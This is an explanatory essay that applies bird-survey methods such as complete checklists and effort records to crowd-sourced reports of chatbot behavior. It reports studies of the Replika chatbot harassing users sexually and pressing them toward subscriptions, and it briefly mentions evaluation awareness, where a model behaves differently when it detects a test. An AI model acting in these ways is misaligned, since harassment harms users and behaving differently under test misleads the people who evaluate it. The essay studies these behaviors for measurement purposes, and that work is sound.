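# Citizen-science observation standards as a model for crowd-sourced reports of chatbot behavior

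## How amateur bird records became scientific data, and what chatbot enthusiasts report

Citizen science is research in which volunteers collect the data. Birdwatching is one of its oldest branches, with volunteers in North America sending in organized records since the 1880s. Biologists now use such records to estimate which species are declining and where. A newer group of amateurs watches chatbots, which are programs that converse using a large language model (a system trained on huge amounts of text to predict how a piece of writing continues). These amateurs talk with models for hours or weeks and post what strikes them, such as a complaint, an odd preference or a recurring theme. Nobody can yet combine these posts the way biologists can pool a million bird records into a map, and the naturalists' methods are an obvious place to look for help.

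### From the Christmas count to eBird

The data artist Jer Thorp, in *Birds Through A Knowing Glass*, dates the first coordinated effort to collect bird records in North America to 1881, when Wells W. Cooke started a program on the timing of migration. Its volunteers had mailed in nearly six million cards by the time it closed in 1970. But for much of the 20th century, most of what birders saw stayed in their own notebooks. They wrote to museum curators and journals about rarities, such as stray gulls, so their letters contained almost no information about common birds like robins.

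In 1900 the ornithologist Frank Chapman proposed that people count birds at Christmas instead of competing to shoot them, then a holiday custom. According to Audubon's *About the Christmas Bird Count*, 27 birders ran 25 counts that first year and found around 90 species. Volunteers now choose a date between December 14 and January 5, go out within a circle 15 miles across, and count every bird they see or hear in 24 hours, including common ones such as robins. Audubon's *Summary of the 125th CBC (2024-2025)* reports that more than 83,000 people in 2,693 circles tallied about 44.3 million birds that winter.

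That total is far below the one from the 73rd count, half a century earlier, when a quarter as many observers (20,373, in 1,031 circles) counted 71.2 million birds. Audubon treats the fall as a warning about bird populations. A raw total is a crude measure, since the set of circles has changed a lot, but the comparison is still useful because the organizers kept the season and method fixed and recorded how much counting was done. Without those records, nobody could rule out that today's volunteers spend less time looking.

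The next step was to get birders to record their ordinary days of birding in a form a computer could read. In 1975 Jacques Larivée began to collect and digitize checklists from Québec. Local birders filled in his sheets instead of keeping their own lists, and over four decades the database, ÉPOQ, grew past ten million records. ÉPOQ was the main inspiration for eBird, which the Cornell Lab of Ornithology and the National Audubon Society launched in 2002. eBird accepts a list from any place on any day. It passed one billion observations in 2021 and two billion in June 2025, and 140,000 people used it for the first time in 2025, according to Birding Wire's *Milestones at the Cornell Lab* (2026). More than 2,000 volunteers review the unusual entries.

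Scientists can use this large collection to track local changes in bird populations. *North American bird declines are greatest where species are most abundant* (Johnston, Rodewald and colleagues, 2025) used 36 million eBird checklists from 2007 to 2021 to estimate how the numbers of 495 species had changed within grid cells 27 kilometers wide. Three quarters of the species were declining overall, but 97% of the species were increasing in some parts of their range and decreasing in others, a pattern that continental averages hide. For 83% of species, the trend was worse where the bird was most common. Conservationists can act on these results because they show which places are losing the most birds.

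The difficulty was that eBird has no fixed protocol. People go where they like, and the participants change from year to year. The Cornell Lab's identification app, Merlin, gained 9.6 million new users in 2025 and can recognize 2,066 species by sound, so a beginner's list today may well include birds that the same beginner would have missed in 2007. A rise in reported warblers could therefore come from more warblers or from more people using the app. To account for this, Johnston and colleagues used a machine-learning model that separates changes in bird populations from changes in where people go, how long they search and how skilled they are. They also ran simulations for every species to learn how often the method would catch a real trend and how often it would report a false one. They modeled 573 species and published results for the 495 whose trends came out as reliable. This work was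 possible only because the lists recorded how people searched as well as which birds they found.

### Structured, semi-structured and casual records

Ecologists sort volunteer projects by how much the organizers prescribe. In a structured survey, the organizers set the places, times and method in advance. Audubon classifies the Christmas Bird Count as structured, and *Optimizing future biodiversity sampling by citizen scientists* gives the UK Butterfly Monitoring Scheme as a typical example.

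A semi-structured project lets volunteers choose where and when to go, but asks them to describe how they searched as well as what they found. In eBird, the best-known example, volunteers can record their effort with each list, such as the hours they spent and the distance they walked. *Facilitating Large‐Scale Bird Biodiversity Data Collection in Citizen Science* defines the category as checklists with optional effort information.

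Casual records, which ecologists usually call unstructured, come from people who report what they happen to notice. Much of the data on iNaturalist, a website and app for posting sightings of any living thing, is collected this way.

Structured surveys need substantial investment, as Broughton and Pocock point out in *The opportunities for semistructured and effort recording*, while volunteers who record whenever they choose cover far more ground and many more species. But casual records are biased towards whatever catches the eye. One paper's title gives an example: *Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data*. Analysts often cannot measure this bias or correct for it. Kelling, Johnston and colleagues write in *Using Semistructured Surveys to Improve Citizen Science Data for Monitoring Biodiversity* that volunteer data frequently lack the information needed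 to account for the biases observers introduce. They propose semi-structured surveys, which record the observation process along with the species.

A post about a chatbot's strange remark is a casual record. It may be accurate and important, but people post what startled them, so these posts overrepresent surprising behavior, much as casual bird records overrepresent large-bodied birds.

### People who watch chatbots

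In April 2026 Anna Salamon, a co-founder of the Center for Applied Rationality, published *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* on the forum LessWrong. Salamon calls herself a beginner and expects some of her claims to be wrong. With help from Anthropic's model Claude, she took less than an hour to set up a remote server and software that let two running copies of Claude message each other. She also ran a small version of Qwen, a Chinese model, on her laptop.

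Salamon also describes a pattern across several outputs. She had Claude and Qwen write short stories, and every one seemed to her to share a theme. Each had a character whose skills were of no use in their surroundings, and who was attentive to the present but faintly longed for a better fit. She found the same theme in a Claude story that someone else had prompted. To Salamon, this resembled the situation of the models themselves. She also gives a duller explanation, that this may just be the most typical story for a model to write, and says why she doubts it. Her post cannot settle the matter, because the stories are few and she identified the theme herself after spending weeks with the models. A test would need many stories, some by human writers, and readers who did not know which were which.

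A footnote describes something closer to a single sighting. Salamon had given the models custom instructions meant to make them readier to push back, then asked them to do many hours of introspective exercises. After a while the two Claude copies complained and wanted to do something "less navel-gazey". She suggested stories, and they accepted. Qwen did not complain directly, but it seemed to her to be suffering, so she offered it a break, which it welcomed. The difference between objecting unasked and agreeing to a suggestion matters to anyone who wants to count such events.

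Another long-term observer replied in the comments with links to similar material, including examples of Claude Sonnet 4.5 expressing what looked like its own desire for variety. The two reports seem to agree, but it is hard to say whether they describe the same behavior. Salamon does not say which version of Claude the two complaining copies were, her instructions invited objections, and neither observer says how many conversations showed nothing similar.

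Other commenters worried about the observers. One feared that people who study models by spending long periods with them, as Jane Goodall did with chimpanzees, end up with their judgment "subtly warped" about how meaningful the outputs are, but acknowledged having only about one and a half cases as evidence. As an experiment, a second commenter talked every day for a week with a model that had a name and an animated face, and afterward found it hard to shake the sense that something real was there. A third suggested that a model's reply can put into words a half-formed idea that only the user knows, so it feels deep to that user and flat to everyone else.

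One commenter in the thread wrote that people who lose their bearings in conversations with models are much more likely to be loud about it than people who have similar conversations and stay level-headed. If so, the public posts give a poor picture of the enthusiasts as well as of the models, and the worry about warped judgment rests partly on the most vocal cases.

Larissa Schiavo makes a good argument for studying chatbots through naturalism in a 2026 newsletter essay, which Mark Carrigan quotes at length in *Naturalism in the study of LLMs*. Naturalism is an old and mostly qualitative method in which researchers observe their subjects where they live, without an experiment, and take notes. Schiavo does not think anecdotes are enough. She says good naturalists notice recurring patterns, name them, and pass the questions on to people who build controlled tests or tools for examining a model's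 internals. She adds that observation is more important given recent results on evaluation awareness, where a model picks up signs that it is being tested. Such a model may behave differently in a test than in ordinary use. Carrigan agrees that observation is needed, but warns that models continually adapt to the person they are talking with, far more than human subjects adapt to a visiting researcher.

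The hand-off that Schiavo describes has worked before. Holtzman and Tan (2025), in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, distinguish exploratory prompting, which means trying new inputs to see what turns up, from prompting studies, which vary the input systematically to confirm a hypothesis. In their example, researchers exploring an early version of GPT-4 reported a series of surprising abilities, and later studies showed that some of these were patchy. For instance, the model could decode a simple letter-shifting cipher but had trouble encoding a message in it. The enthusiasts lack an intermediate step, some way to tell which of the many oddities they post deserve a controlled study.

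### Why one prompt gets many answers

A birder who doubts a record can at least assume that a robin in the next park is the same sort of animal, but people checking a chatbot report need to be careful about assuming that they are dealing with the same sort of chatbot.

A language model uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The software picks a token, usually partly at random, adds it to the text and runs the model again. An unlikely word near the start can change the rest of the reply, so two people who ask the same model the same question on the same day may get a cheerful answer and a grumpy one. Operators can reduce or remove the randomness. Even then, tiny differences in the computer's arithmetic can change which token is picked when two are nearly equally likely, and Holtzman and Tan call the models only "(almost)"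 deterministic.

A report that mentions only "Claude" or "GPT" doesn't identify the model, because each name covers a family of distinct trained systems. Claude Opus 4.6, which Salamon used for one of her exercises, may not behave like Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company can also replace the version behind a product without changing the product's name.

The system prompt is a set of instructions that the company or a developer places before the user's first message. People using an ordinary chat app don't normally see it. The instructions might be to be brief, to play a character or, as in Salamon's case, to feel free to object. Holtzman and Tan cite a series of studies in which slight edits to a prompt drastically changed a system's performance.

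The harness is the software around the model. It sets the instructions, the memory, the tools the model can use and the reasoning effort, which is roughly how much working-out the model produces before it answers. Salamon's program for passing messages between two copies of Claude is a small harness, and it shows why the harness matters. Each copy read what the other wrote, so if one complained first, the other may have been repeating it. A careful recorder would hesitate to count the two complaints as separate sightings.

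Unlike a birdwatcher, an observer who has saved the full text and settings of a chatbot conversation can go back to the point just before a strange remark, change one thing and run the conversation again, a hundred times if necessary.

In a hypothetical example, two models sometimes write that they would rather end a conversation, even though the subject is ordinary and nobody has asked what they want. Model A does this in 2% of conversations and model B in 4%, with the same system prompt, harness and mix of subjects. A thousand conversations with each should produce about 20 such remarks from A and 40 from B, and someone who read all two thousand transcripts would have decent grounds for saying that B does it more.

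Forum readers are in a much worse position, because they see only the remarks among the 60 that become posts and almost nothing of the 1,940 uneventful conversations. If fifteen posts describe model A and five describe model B, the gap might reflect a difference between the models, the number of people who use each one, or a single enthusiast with a large following who prefers A. More posts of the same kind would not help readers tell which. Bird records once had much the same problem, because birders wrote letters about rare gulls but not about robins. Which controls made it possible for scientists to combine those records, and do the same controls work for reports about chatbots?

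## Complete checklists: recording what was not seen

At the end of every list, eBird asks birders whether they have reported all the species they could identify. If the answer is yes, researchers also know which species the birder did not find. Posts about chatbots almost never record which behaviors did not occur, and without that information nobody can work out how common a behavior is.

### How an omission becomes a zero

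A birder entering a list on eBird chooses a place on a map, then gives the date, start time, duration, distance and type of outing. The site shows the species to expect there at that time of year. The birder types a count beside each one they found, or an X if they didn't count, and then says whether the list is complete.

eBird's *What does 'birding was your primary purpose' mean?* sets out what a yes commits the birder to. Looking for birds must have been the main activity, and the list must include every wild species the birder identified by sight or sound. A list of the day's highlights is incomplete, and so is one that skips the pigeons. But birders don't have to detect every bird or recognize every bird they detect. Someone who can't tell which hawk flew over may enter "hawk sp." or leave it out. A beginner can therefore submit a complete checklist, because the standard is what that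 person could identify on that day.

Researchers add the zeros after they download the data. eBird's guide for researchers shows the steps for the Wood Thrush, a forest songbird, in the state of Georgia. One file has a row for each of the state's 1,120,132 checklists, whether or not it mentions a Wood Thrush. The software has already merged about 130,000 duplicate copies of checklists shared by people who bird together. A second file has a row for each of 41,432 Wood Thrush sightings. The researcher removes the incomplete checklists from both files, limits both to the same region and season, and matches them by checklist number. The software then fills in a zero for each complete checklist that has no matching Wood Thrush sighting.

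The zero means only that the observer did not detect a thrush. One may have been sitting silently in the next tree, so the guide uses "non-detection" instead of "absence". On an incomplete list, a missing thrush could also mean that the birder saw one and didn't write it down, and the researcher can't tell which.

### Why a count of posts gives no rate

Ecologists call sightings without zeros presence-only data. *Bayesian Modeling and MCMC Computation in Linear Logistic Regression for Presence-only Data* (2013) quotes a definition by Pearce and Boyce: observations of an organism "with no reliable data where the species was not found". In eBird's guide, readers look at a map with ten sightings and guess how common the species is. The map looks the same whether the sightings came from 50, 250 or 1,000 checklists. With 50 checklists, the species turned up on 20% of them and is fairly common.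 With 250 the figure is 4%, and with 1,000 it is 1%.

Posts about chatbots have this problem and a further one, because most people who see something odd never post it. The number of posts depends on three quantities:

posts = conversations × rate of the behavior × chance that someone posts a sighting

The hypothetical models A and B from the previous section sometimes write that they would rather end an ordinary conversation. Suppose that A is much more popular than B, and that users of each model post 1% of the cases they see.

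| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 2,000,000 | 250,000 |
| Rate of the behavior | 2% | 4% |
| Sightings | 40,000 | 10,000 |
| Posts | 400 | 100 |
| Sightings expected in 500 fully recorded conversations | 10 | 20 |

Forum readers would see four times as many posts about A, although B is twice as prone to the behavior. In complete checklists covering 500 conversations with each model, B would usually show the higher rate. By chance, A's rate would still equal or exceed B's in roughly 4% of such comparisons, so a few thousand conversations would be better.

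If the companies published their conversation totals, dividing posts by conversations would give 0.02% for A and 0.04% for B. The ratio would now be right, but both rates would be a hundred times too low. The ratio is right only because the example assumes that both groups of users post the same share of their sightings. If B's users posted 3% of theirs, B would collect 300 posts and look six times as prone as A, and nothing in the posts would show that its users were posting a larger share.

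Statistical methods for presence-only data exist, but they need outside information. MaxEnt, for example, is a popular method for mapping where species live. The 2013 paper cites Dorazio's warning that MaxEnt's estimates of how often a species occurs reliably approach the truth, as data accumulate, only if the researcher already knows how common the species is.

A German project on honeybees living outside beekeepers' hives suggests how much goes unreported. *Monitoring Free‐Living Honeybee Colonies in Germany* compares 1,064 volunteer observations of nest sites with 1,491 made by the researchers around Munich. Living colonies made up 76% of the volunteers' reports but 42% of the researchers'. Volunteers also sent no report the following year for 59% of the nests they had found occupied, while the researchers lost track of only 3%. When the researchers assumed that every colony without a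 follow-up report had died, the volunteers' data gave an annual survival rate of about 13%, close to the researchers' own result. Most of the missing reports therefore seem to have been for dead colonies, but the researchers could conclude this only because they had revisited nests themselves.

### Which birds people find worth posting

In *Identifying engaging bird species and traits with community science observations*, Stoudt, Goldstein and de Valpine (2022) measured what people choose to post by comparing eBird, which has complete checklists, with iNaturalist, which doesn't. They describe a bird record as having passed a series of filters. The bird has to be there, and a skilled observer has to be able to see or hear it. On a complete eBird checklist that is roughly enough, because the observer has agreed to list every bird they identify. An iNaturalist user must also care enough to record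 the bird, and nearly always has to photograph it. The researchers call this last filter engagement, and they asked which birds pass it most easily.

They took records from the 48 adjoining US states up to the end of 2019 and divided the map into hexagons measuring 20 kilometers from center to corner. In each hexagon, they compared each species' share of the bird records on iNaturalist with its share on eBird. Because iNaturalist has no checklists, they split each eBird list into single records, one per species. They then used a statistical model to smooth the shares across the map. They scored each species by the typical gap between the two projects. The score shows how much higher or lower the odds are that a new iNaturalist record will be that species, compared with a new eBird record.

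iNaturalist users significantly overreported 52 of the 472 species and underreported 158. The Wild Turkey, Burrowing Owl and Indian Peafowl were among the most overreported, though the peafowl's score may partly reflect eBird's rule against captive birds. For the eight most extreme species, the odds of being reported were between 1.6 and 45 times as high as on eBird. The American Crow was among the most underreported.

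The researchers also tested which traits were associated with a high score. Larger birds did better, with the odds rising by about 36% for each standard deviation of body mass (on a logarithmic scale). Each standard deviation of color contrast raised the odds by about 13%, and birds with small ranges did somewhat better than widespread ones. These average effects are modest, and individual species often deviated from them by much more.

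*Large-bodied birds are over-represented in unstructured citizen science data* compares the same two projects by a simpler method, using 255.7 million eBird records and 1.1 million from iNaturalist. It found biases toward large birds and species that gather in flocks, but no effect of color. It attributes most of the bias toward large birds to photography, since a phone can take a usable picture of a turkey but not of a small bird in a bush. Its explanation for the crow is that birders identify it largely by ear. Stoudt and colleagues note that crows are easy to photograph because they are common, large and bold, and suspect that people just don't find them interesting. Neither team could separate a bird's appeal from the difficulty of photographing it.

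The simpler study also found that the number of records per species on iNaturalist closely tracked the number on eBird, with a correlation (R²) of 0.9. Casual records can therefore be used to distinguish a very common bird from a scarce one. But common birds can outnumber scarce ones a hundred to one, so even with a correlation this high, the figure for any single species could still be off by a factor of two or more. The models in the invented example differ by only a factor of two, so an error of that size could account for the whole difference between them.

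eBird is itself only a baseline, since birders may seek out rarities and favor certain places. Posts about chatbots don't even have a baseline that good. A modest set of complete checklists would provide one, and comparing it with the forums would show which behaviors people there exaggerate and which they ignore.

### What bulk complaints can show

*AI-induced sexual harassment* (2025), a Drexel University study, examines user complaints about Replika, an app that offers a chatbot as a friend or romantic partner. The researchers collected 154,315 English reviews from the Google Play Store, written between September 2017 and October 2023. They removed very short and very long reviews, then used software to keep only the negative ones, which left 35,105. GPT-3.5 identified 1,040 of these as complaints of sexual harassment by the chatbot. Two people checked them and rejected 240 as false positives,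 leaving 800.

These 800 reviews are strong evidence that something was wrong with the app. Users described advances that continued after they had said no, or after they had set the chatbot to act as a brother or a mentor. In 106 reviews the chatbot sent or asked for unwanted photos, and in 93 the advances seemed designed to sell a subscription. So many separate accounts of the same specific conduct are hard to explain as misunderstandings. But 317 of the 800 gave too little detail for the researchers to identify the context of the harassment.

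The 800 reviews make up 2.3% of the negative reviews and about 0.5% of all the reviews collected, but neither figure is the share of Replika users who experienced harassment. Most users never write a review, those who do may have had one conversation or a thousand, and the researchers warn that complaints overrepresent bad experiences. Neuroscience News' *AI Companion Chatbots Linked to Rising Reports of Harassment and Harm*, which reproduces the university's announcement, nevertheless says that "22% of users" experienced a persistent disregard for their boundaries. The 22% is a share of the 800 reviews, which the researchers had already selected because they described harassment.

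The study is more informative about change over time, because the researchers divided each month's complaints by that month's reviews. The share rose after September 2022, when Replika's avatars began sending selfies, and peaked at 2.97% that December, when the company extended erotic selfies to male avatars. It fell after the company restricted sexual features. User growth can't explain the rise, because the measure is a share of reviews. Press coverage can prompt people to complain, but it is an unlikely cause of the rise because the peak came just before the press took up the story. The fall is harder to interpret because the press coverage and the restrictions came close together, though the restrictions are the most likely cause.

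Comparing models requires more than this. In *Towards Trustworthy AI*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2025) collected Reddit discussions of seven chatbots from 51 forums, dating from ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to June 2025. Filtering left 4,438 posts and 48,797 comments. The researchers used GPT-4.1-mini to sort the problems people described into seven categories from a US government framework for managing AI risk. It chose the right category for 87% of the 200 entries that the researchers had also sorted by hand.

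More than half of the reported problems (58%) concerned validity and reliability, such as invented facts or misunderstood requests. Safety accounted for 6% and privacy for 4%. The mix varied by chatbot, and the researchers call each one's pattern a "risk fingerprint". ChatGPT drew more complaints about safety than expected from its overall total, Gemini more about privacy, and Claude more about security and resilience, mostly outages and other disruptions.

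These percentages are shares of complaints, so a high share for safety doesn't mean that a chatbot is less safe. If two chatbots each draw 10 safety complaints per 100,000 conversations, but one also draws 90 complaints about reliability and the other 190, safety makes up 10% of the first chatbot's complaints and 5% of the second's. The second looks safer only because it draws more complaints about reliability.

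Reddit adds its own filters. The researchers collected top-ranking posts, so readers' votes helped choose the sample. People who follow a forum for models they run on their own computers probably notice different faults from people who use ChatGPT for homework. Li and colleagues advise against interpreting the differences as causal. Their work is most useful for learning what kinds of trouble users notice, which anyone drawing up a checklist needs to know.

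### What a chatbot checklist would contain

A birder can list every bird they identify because a park has only so many species, but a chatbot does too many things in a conversation for anyone to list them all. Stoudt and colleagues note that a complete checklist would also be impossible on iNaturalist, since a user probably detects hundreds of plants, animals and fungi for each one they report. A chatbot checklist would therefore have to be complete only for a short, fixed list of behaviors, perhaps five to ten, each with a definition that two strangers would apply the same way.

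The observer would declare a period in advance, such as the coming week or the next 50 conversations, and fill in the checklist for every conversation in it, including the dull ones. Each behavior would get one of three marks: seen, not seen, or not looked for. The third mark is necessary because people use chatbots while thinking about other things. Someone who copied code out of a long reply and skipped the rest can't say what the rest contained.

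Here is how one observer's totals might look after 50 conversations.

| Behavior | Seen | Not seen | Not looked for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes, unasked, that it would rather do something else | 2 | 36 | 12 |
| Accepts a break when the user offers one | 3 | 1 | 46 |
| Makes a sexual or romantic remark that the user did not invite | 0 | 50 | 0 |

The rate for the first behavior is 2 out of 38, or about 5%, because the observer didn't check the other 12 conversations for it. The second row covers only the four conversations in which the observer offered a break. Keeping these two rows separate preserves the distinction in Salamon's account between complaining unasked and accepting an offer. No one would write a post about the third row, but it is informative. If the chatbot made such remarks in 6% of this person's conversations, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be less than one in twenty.

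The observer has to choose the recording period beforehand, and eBird's own advice is a little loose on this. It suggests that someone who notices a Golden Eagle overhead could stay for five minutes, look for other birds and submit a proper list. That is better than reporting the eagle alone, but a list started because of an eagle is certain to include one, and enough such lists would make eagles look more common than they are. The temptation to start a list this way would be stronger with chatbots, since a strange remark is what would remind an enthusiast to start recording.

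Even a perfect checklist covers only the conversations its observer had. Complete lists largely remove the bias from recording some species and ignoring others, but according to eBird's guide, birders still favor places that are near home or known to be good for birds. Similarly, volunteers who like to ask chatbots about consciousness would produce accurate rates for those conversations, but the rates may not apply to other conversations. Checklists would also need some record of effort, such as the number of retries.

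A fixed list will miss behaviors that nobody thought to include, and enthusiasts are most useful when they notice something new. In eBird, birders can report species that aren't on the list they are shown by using the "+ Add Species" button, which opens the full catalog of the world's birds. eBird asks for documentation with any rarity. A chatbot checklist could end with an open line for unlisted behaviors.

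The open line would be less useful than eBird's button, though. Once a birder adds an unexpected species, researchers can go back through years of complete checklists and count zeros for it, because those observers were recording every bird they could identify. Chatbot observers would not have been checking for a newly described behavior, so sightings on the open line would remain presence-only data until the organizers added the behavior to the list. Observers who had saved their conversations could search them again, which birders can't do with a past walk.

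The other worry is that observers will get bored. If a behavior turns up in 2% of conversations, more than a third of honest 50-conversation checklists will contain no sightings of it, and a project needs those lists as much as the others. eBird spares its volunteers most of the work by telling them not to type zeros, since leaving a species off a complete checklist already implies one. It also encourages short outings and tells birders that only complete lists are used in its maps of abundance and population trends. A chatbot form could likewise start with every behavior set to "not seen", and the observer would change only the exceptions and confirm the whole list once at the end.

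But if an observer carelessly answers yes, everything they ignored becomes a false zero. eBird already has this problem. Cormier (2017), replying in a discussion group for eBird users in Nova Scotia, explained that reviewers ask people to correct lists they have wrongly marked as complete, and invalidate the lists if nobody answers. Such lists are easy to miss, though. The page where reviewers checked a rare bird didn't show whether the list was marked as complete, and reviewers didn't see a list without unusual birds unless somebody came across it by chance.

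False zeros should be easier to find in a chatbot project if volunteers agree to share some of their conversations. An organizer could read a random 20 of those an observer had marked "not seen". If two contained a plain complaint, the organizer could estimate that about 10% of that observer's zeros were false.

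## Effort: how much looking lay behind each sighting

A checklist without a Wood Thrush is stronger evidence that the bird was absent if the birder walked through the woods for two hours at dawn than if they stood by the road for two minutes. Chatbot reports need a record of effort too, because someone who asks a question fifty times has far more chances of getting a strange answer than someone who asks it once.

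### What eBird records about a search

Every list needs a protocol, which is eBird's term for the type of outing. eBird's *What is a protocol, and which do I choose?* lists four basic ones. Birders choose "stationary" if they stayed in one place and "traveling" if they moved. "Incidental" covers birds they noticed while doing something else, such as a hawk on a road sign, and "historical" covers old outings whose details are incomplete. On stationary and traveling lists, they give the party size, start time, duration and any distance traveled. eBird's phone app can fill in the protocol, duration and distance from a GPS track.

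Researchers first use these details to filter lists. eBird's guide recommends keeping only stationary and traveling lists that lasted no more than 6 hours, covered no more than 10 kilometers, had no more than 10 observers and moved no faster than 100 kilometers an hour. The limits remove some very odd lists, including ones with 180 observers, but discard little data. In the Georgia data, more than 95% of traveling lists were under 10 kilometers. The distance limit suits maps with a resolution of about 3 kilometers, and a finer map needs a stricter limit. eBird gives birders tighter limits, asking them to keep traveling lists under 5 miles and stationary lists under 3 hours, and says that lists under a mile or an hour are better still.

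The remaining lists still vary a lot in effort, so researchers also put the start time, duration, distance and party size into a statistical model, which estimates how each one changes the chance of recording the species. They can then predict what birders would have found in each place if they had all searched the same way at the best time of day.

The Georgia data show why the model has to be flexible. Birders recorded Wood Thrushes most often in the early morning. The share of lists with a thrush rose with search time up to about three and a half hours, then seemed to fall. The drop may be chance, because few lists are that long, or people on very long outings may be birding differently.

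### Why dividing by hours can mislead

Analysts of the Christmas Bird Count have used a simpler correction, dividing the number of birds by the number of party-hours. A party-hour is one hour in the field by one group of people birding together, however many are in the group. Link and Sauer (1999) pointed out in *On the importance of controlling for effort* that effort has grown substantially, so raw counts may exaggerate increases and hide declines. Researchers have also tried dividing by miles, by area and by the number of observers, but most comparisons favored party-hours, according to Dunn, Francis and colleagues (2005) in *Enhancing the Scientific Value of the Christmas Bird Count*.

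Dividing birds by hours is correct only if twice the hours produce twice the birds. Dunn and colleagues, a panel that Audubon had asked to review the count, identify two kinds of bird for which this is false. Ducks gather on whatever open water there is, so the first party to reach the lake counts nearly all of them. Counts of large, conspicuous birds such as hawks rise with effort, but only to a point. The table shows invented counts from a circle where neither population changes.

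| Party-hours | Ducks | Ducks per party-hour | Hawks | Hawks per party-hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 500 | 25.0 | 37 | 1.8 |
| 40 | 500 | 12.5 | 61 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 500 | 6.3 | 78 | 1.0 |

If volunteers put in four times the hours, dividing the counts by hours makes the ducks appear to fall by three quarters, although the raw count was right. The hawks appear to double in the raw count and to fall by almost half after division. The panel warned that counts per unit of effort can be more biased than uncorrected counts.

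Link and Sauer (1999), in *Controlling for varying effort in count surveys*, let the data choose the shape of the correction. They assume that the expected count is proportional to

exp(B × effort^p)

where B sets the strength and direction of the effect and p sets the shape of the curve. For any fixed p, this is an ordinary regression on the logarithm of the count. The analyst runs it for a range of values of p and keeps the one that fits best. Link and Sauer did this for six species in five regions, using counts from 1959 to 1988.

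The invented hawk counts follow the curve with B = −20 and p = −1, which gives factors of 0.37, 0.61 and 0.78. Dividing each count by its factor gives about 100 hawks in every row, the number that the count would approach with unlimited effort. For the ducks, B is zero, so their counts need no correction. A later version of the model replaces effort^p with (effort^p − 1)/p and measures effort relative to the average. As p approaches zero, the correction factor becomes effort^B, and dividing by party-hours is the special case where B is 1.

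This method needs many circles, and a curve based on all of them may be wrong for any one circle. It also can't correct for a change in the kind of effort. More and more participants watched feeders from indoors, and organizers recorded their hours separately but added their birds to everyone else's. Dunn and colleagues asked for separate bird totals. The National Audubon Society's *Guide to Christmas Bird Count party miles and hours* (2010) tells organizers to record daytime field parties separately from feeder-watchers and from people looking for owls at night. The recorded hours can also be wrong, and Peterson's *Erroneous Party-Hour Data and a Proposed Method of Correcting Observer Effort* (1995) proposes a way to correct them.

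### How retries make a rare behavior look typical

Suppose a chatbot complains about its task in a fraction p of conversations. The chance of no complaint in one conversation is 1 − p, and the chance of none in n conversations is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one sighting is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 2%, an observer has an 18% chance of seeing a complaint in 10 conversations and a 64% chance in 50. Reaching 95% takes 149 conversations. Returns diminish, as they did with the hawks. The first ten conversations add 18 percentage points, while the last ten of the fifty add only 8.

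If a hundred people each go looking for a complaint and stop when they get one or after 50 conversations, about 64 of them will succeed. If each posts only the successful conversation, readers see 64 transcripts that all contain a complaint, and may reasonably conclude that the chatbot complains all the time. It would help a little if the 64 also said how many conversations they had needed. The average would be about 21, which suggests a rate of nearly 5%. Readers can get the right answer only if the other 36 people also report their 50 uneventful conversations each. The total is then about 3,170 conversations with 64 complaints, or 2%. Stopping at the first success doesn't harm this estimate as long as the people who gave up also report.

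Tests of real models show the same effect. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) describes a safety test of Gemma, a Google model, with about 5,700 prompts. When the researchers collected five answers per prompt, 84 prompts produced at least one unsafe answer. When they collected more answers from the same model, the number more than tripled to 290, although the share of answers that were unsafe stayed at 0.63%. A headline about how many prompts "can break" Gemma would therefore depend on how many answers the researchers collected.

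Retries can even change which model looks better. In *Bank-World* (2026), two models each attempted 25 banking tasks eight times. The Gemini model completed 19 tasks at least once but none all eight times. The Opus model completed 17 at least once and 6 all eight times. Gemini would look better if someone posted only each model's best attempts, but a bank that needed the same result every day would prefer Opus.

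The formula holds only if every try has the same chance of success and no try affects another. *Bank-World* states these conditions, along with a fixed setup, for its own repeated-attempt figures. Chatbot users can easily break them, for instance by leaving on a memory feature that carries details from one conversation into the next.

Retrying a single prompt is also different from trying many. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages the results, because a model finds some problems much harder than others. Suppose that half of prompts lead to a complaint 4% of the time and the other half never do. The average is still 2%. An observer who uses 50 different prompts has a 64% chance of at least one complaint, but an observer who picks one prompt and repeats it 50 times has only a 44% chance, because half of such observers pick a prompt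 that never leads to a complaint.

### Measuring effort with a chatbot

A chatbot report needs its own effort variables, and software can record most of them.

| What to record | Can a program log it? |
|---|---|
| Conversations opened, including dull ones | Yes, within one app or account |
| Turns in each conversation | Yes |
| Regenerated answers | Yes, if the software keeps the answers it replaces |
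| Prompts tried and discarded | Partly; the observer has to mark which prompts had the same aim |
| Stopping rule | No; the observer has to write it down before starting |
| Ordinary use or a deliberate search | No |

The last row serves the same purpose as eBird's protocol. Regenerated answers need their own row because they are a different kind of effort from new conversations, as feeder hours are from field hours. Regenerating an answer leaves the earlier conversation unchanged. If an observer regenerates the fortieth answer 50 times and gets 30 complaints, the rate at that point in that conversation is about 60%, but perhaps only one conversation in a thousand reaches such a point.

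Some AI assistants already keep much of this record. Claude Code and Codex, which write and run software for their users, save a log of every session by default, with the model's name, the user's messages, the visible replies, the commands the assistant ran and a time for each event. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) at the University of Washington collected logs of 4,265 sessions from 43 developers, covering September 2025 to June 2026.

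Some obvious measures of effort would work badly. Elapsed time is a natural measure for birders, but in these logs of coding sessions, waiting for the human took up 92% of session time, since people leave sessions open for hours or days. The number of sessions is not much better. At least half of the sessions contained a single request, but the average was 9 and the longest 1% had 137 or more. A project that counted each session as one try would treat a quick question and a week's work as equal. Requests or steps (single calls to the model) are fairer units. Coding sessions are not typical conversations, but people probably leave ordinary chat windows open too.

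To protect privacy, Zhu and colleagues removed the text of the messages before releasing the data, and kept only lengths, times and similar details. Nobody can search the public logs for complaints, but they show how much use there was. An enthusiast who doesn't want to publish private conversations could share the same kind of record to support a count of sightings. SyFI's *TraceLab* website, run by the same group, has a tool that removes the text on the user's computer before uploading anything. The group's public collection had grown to 8,058 sessions from 52 users by July 24, 2026.

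### Thirteen agents with thirty hours each

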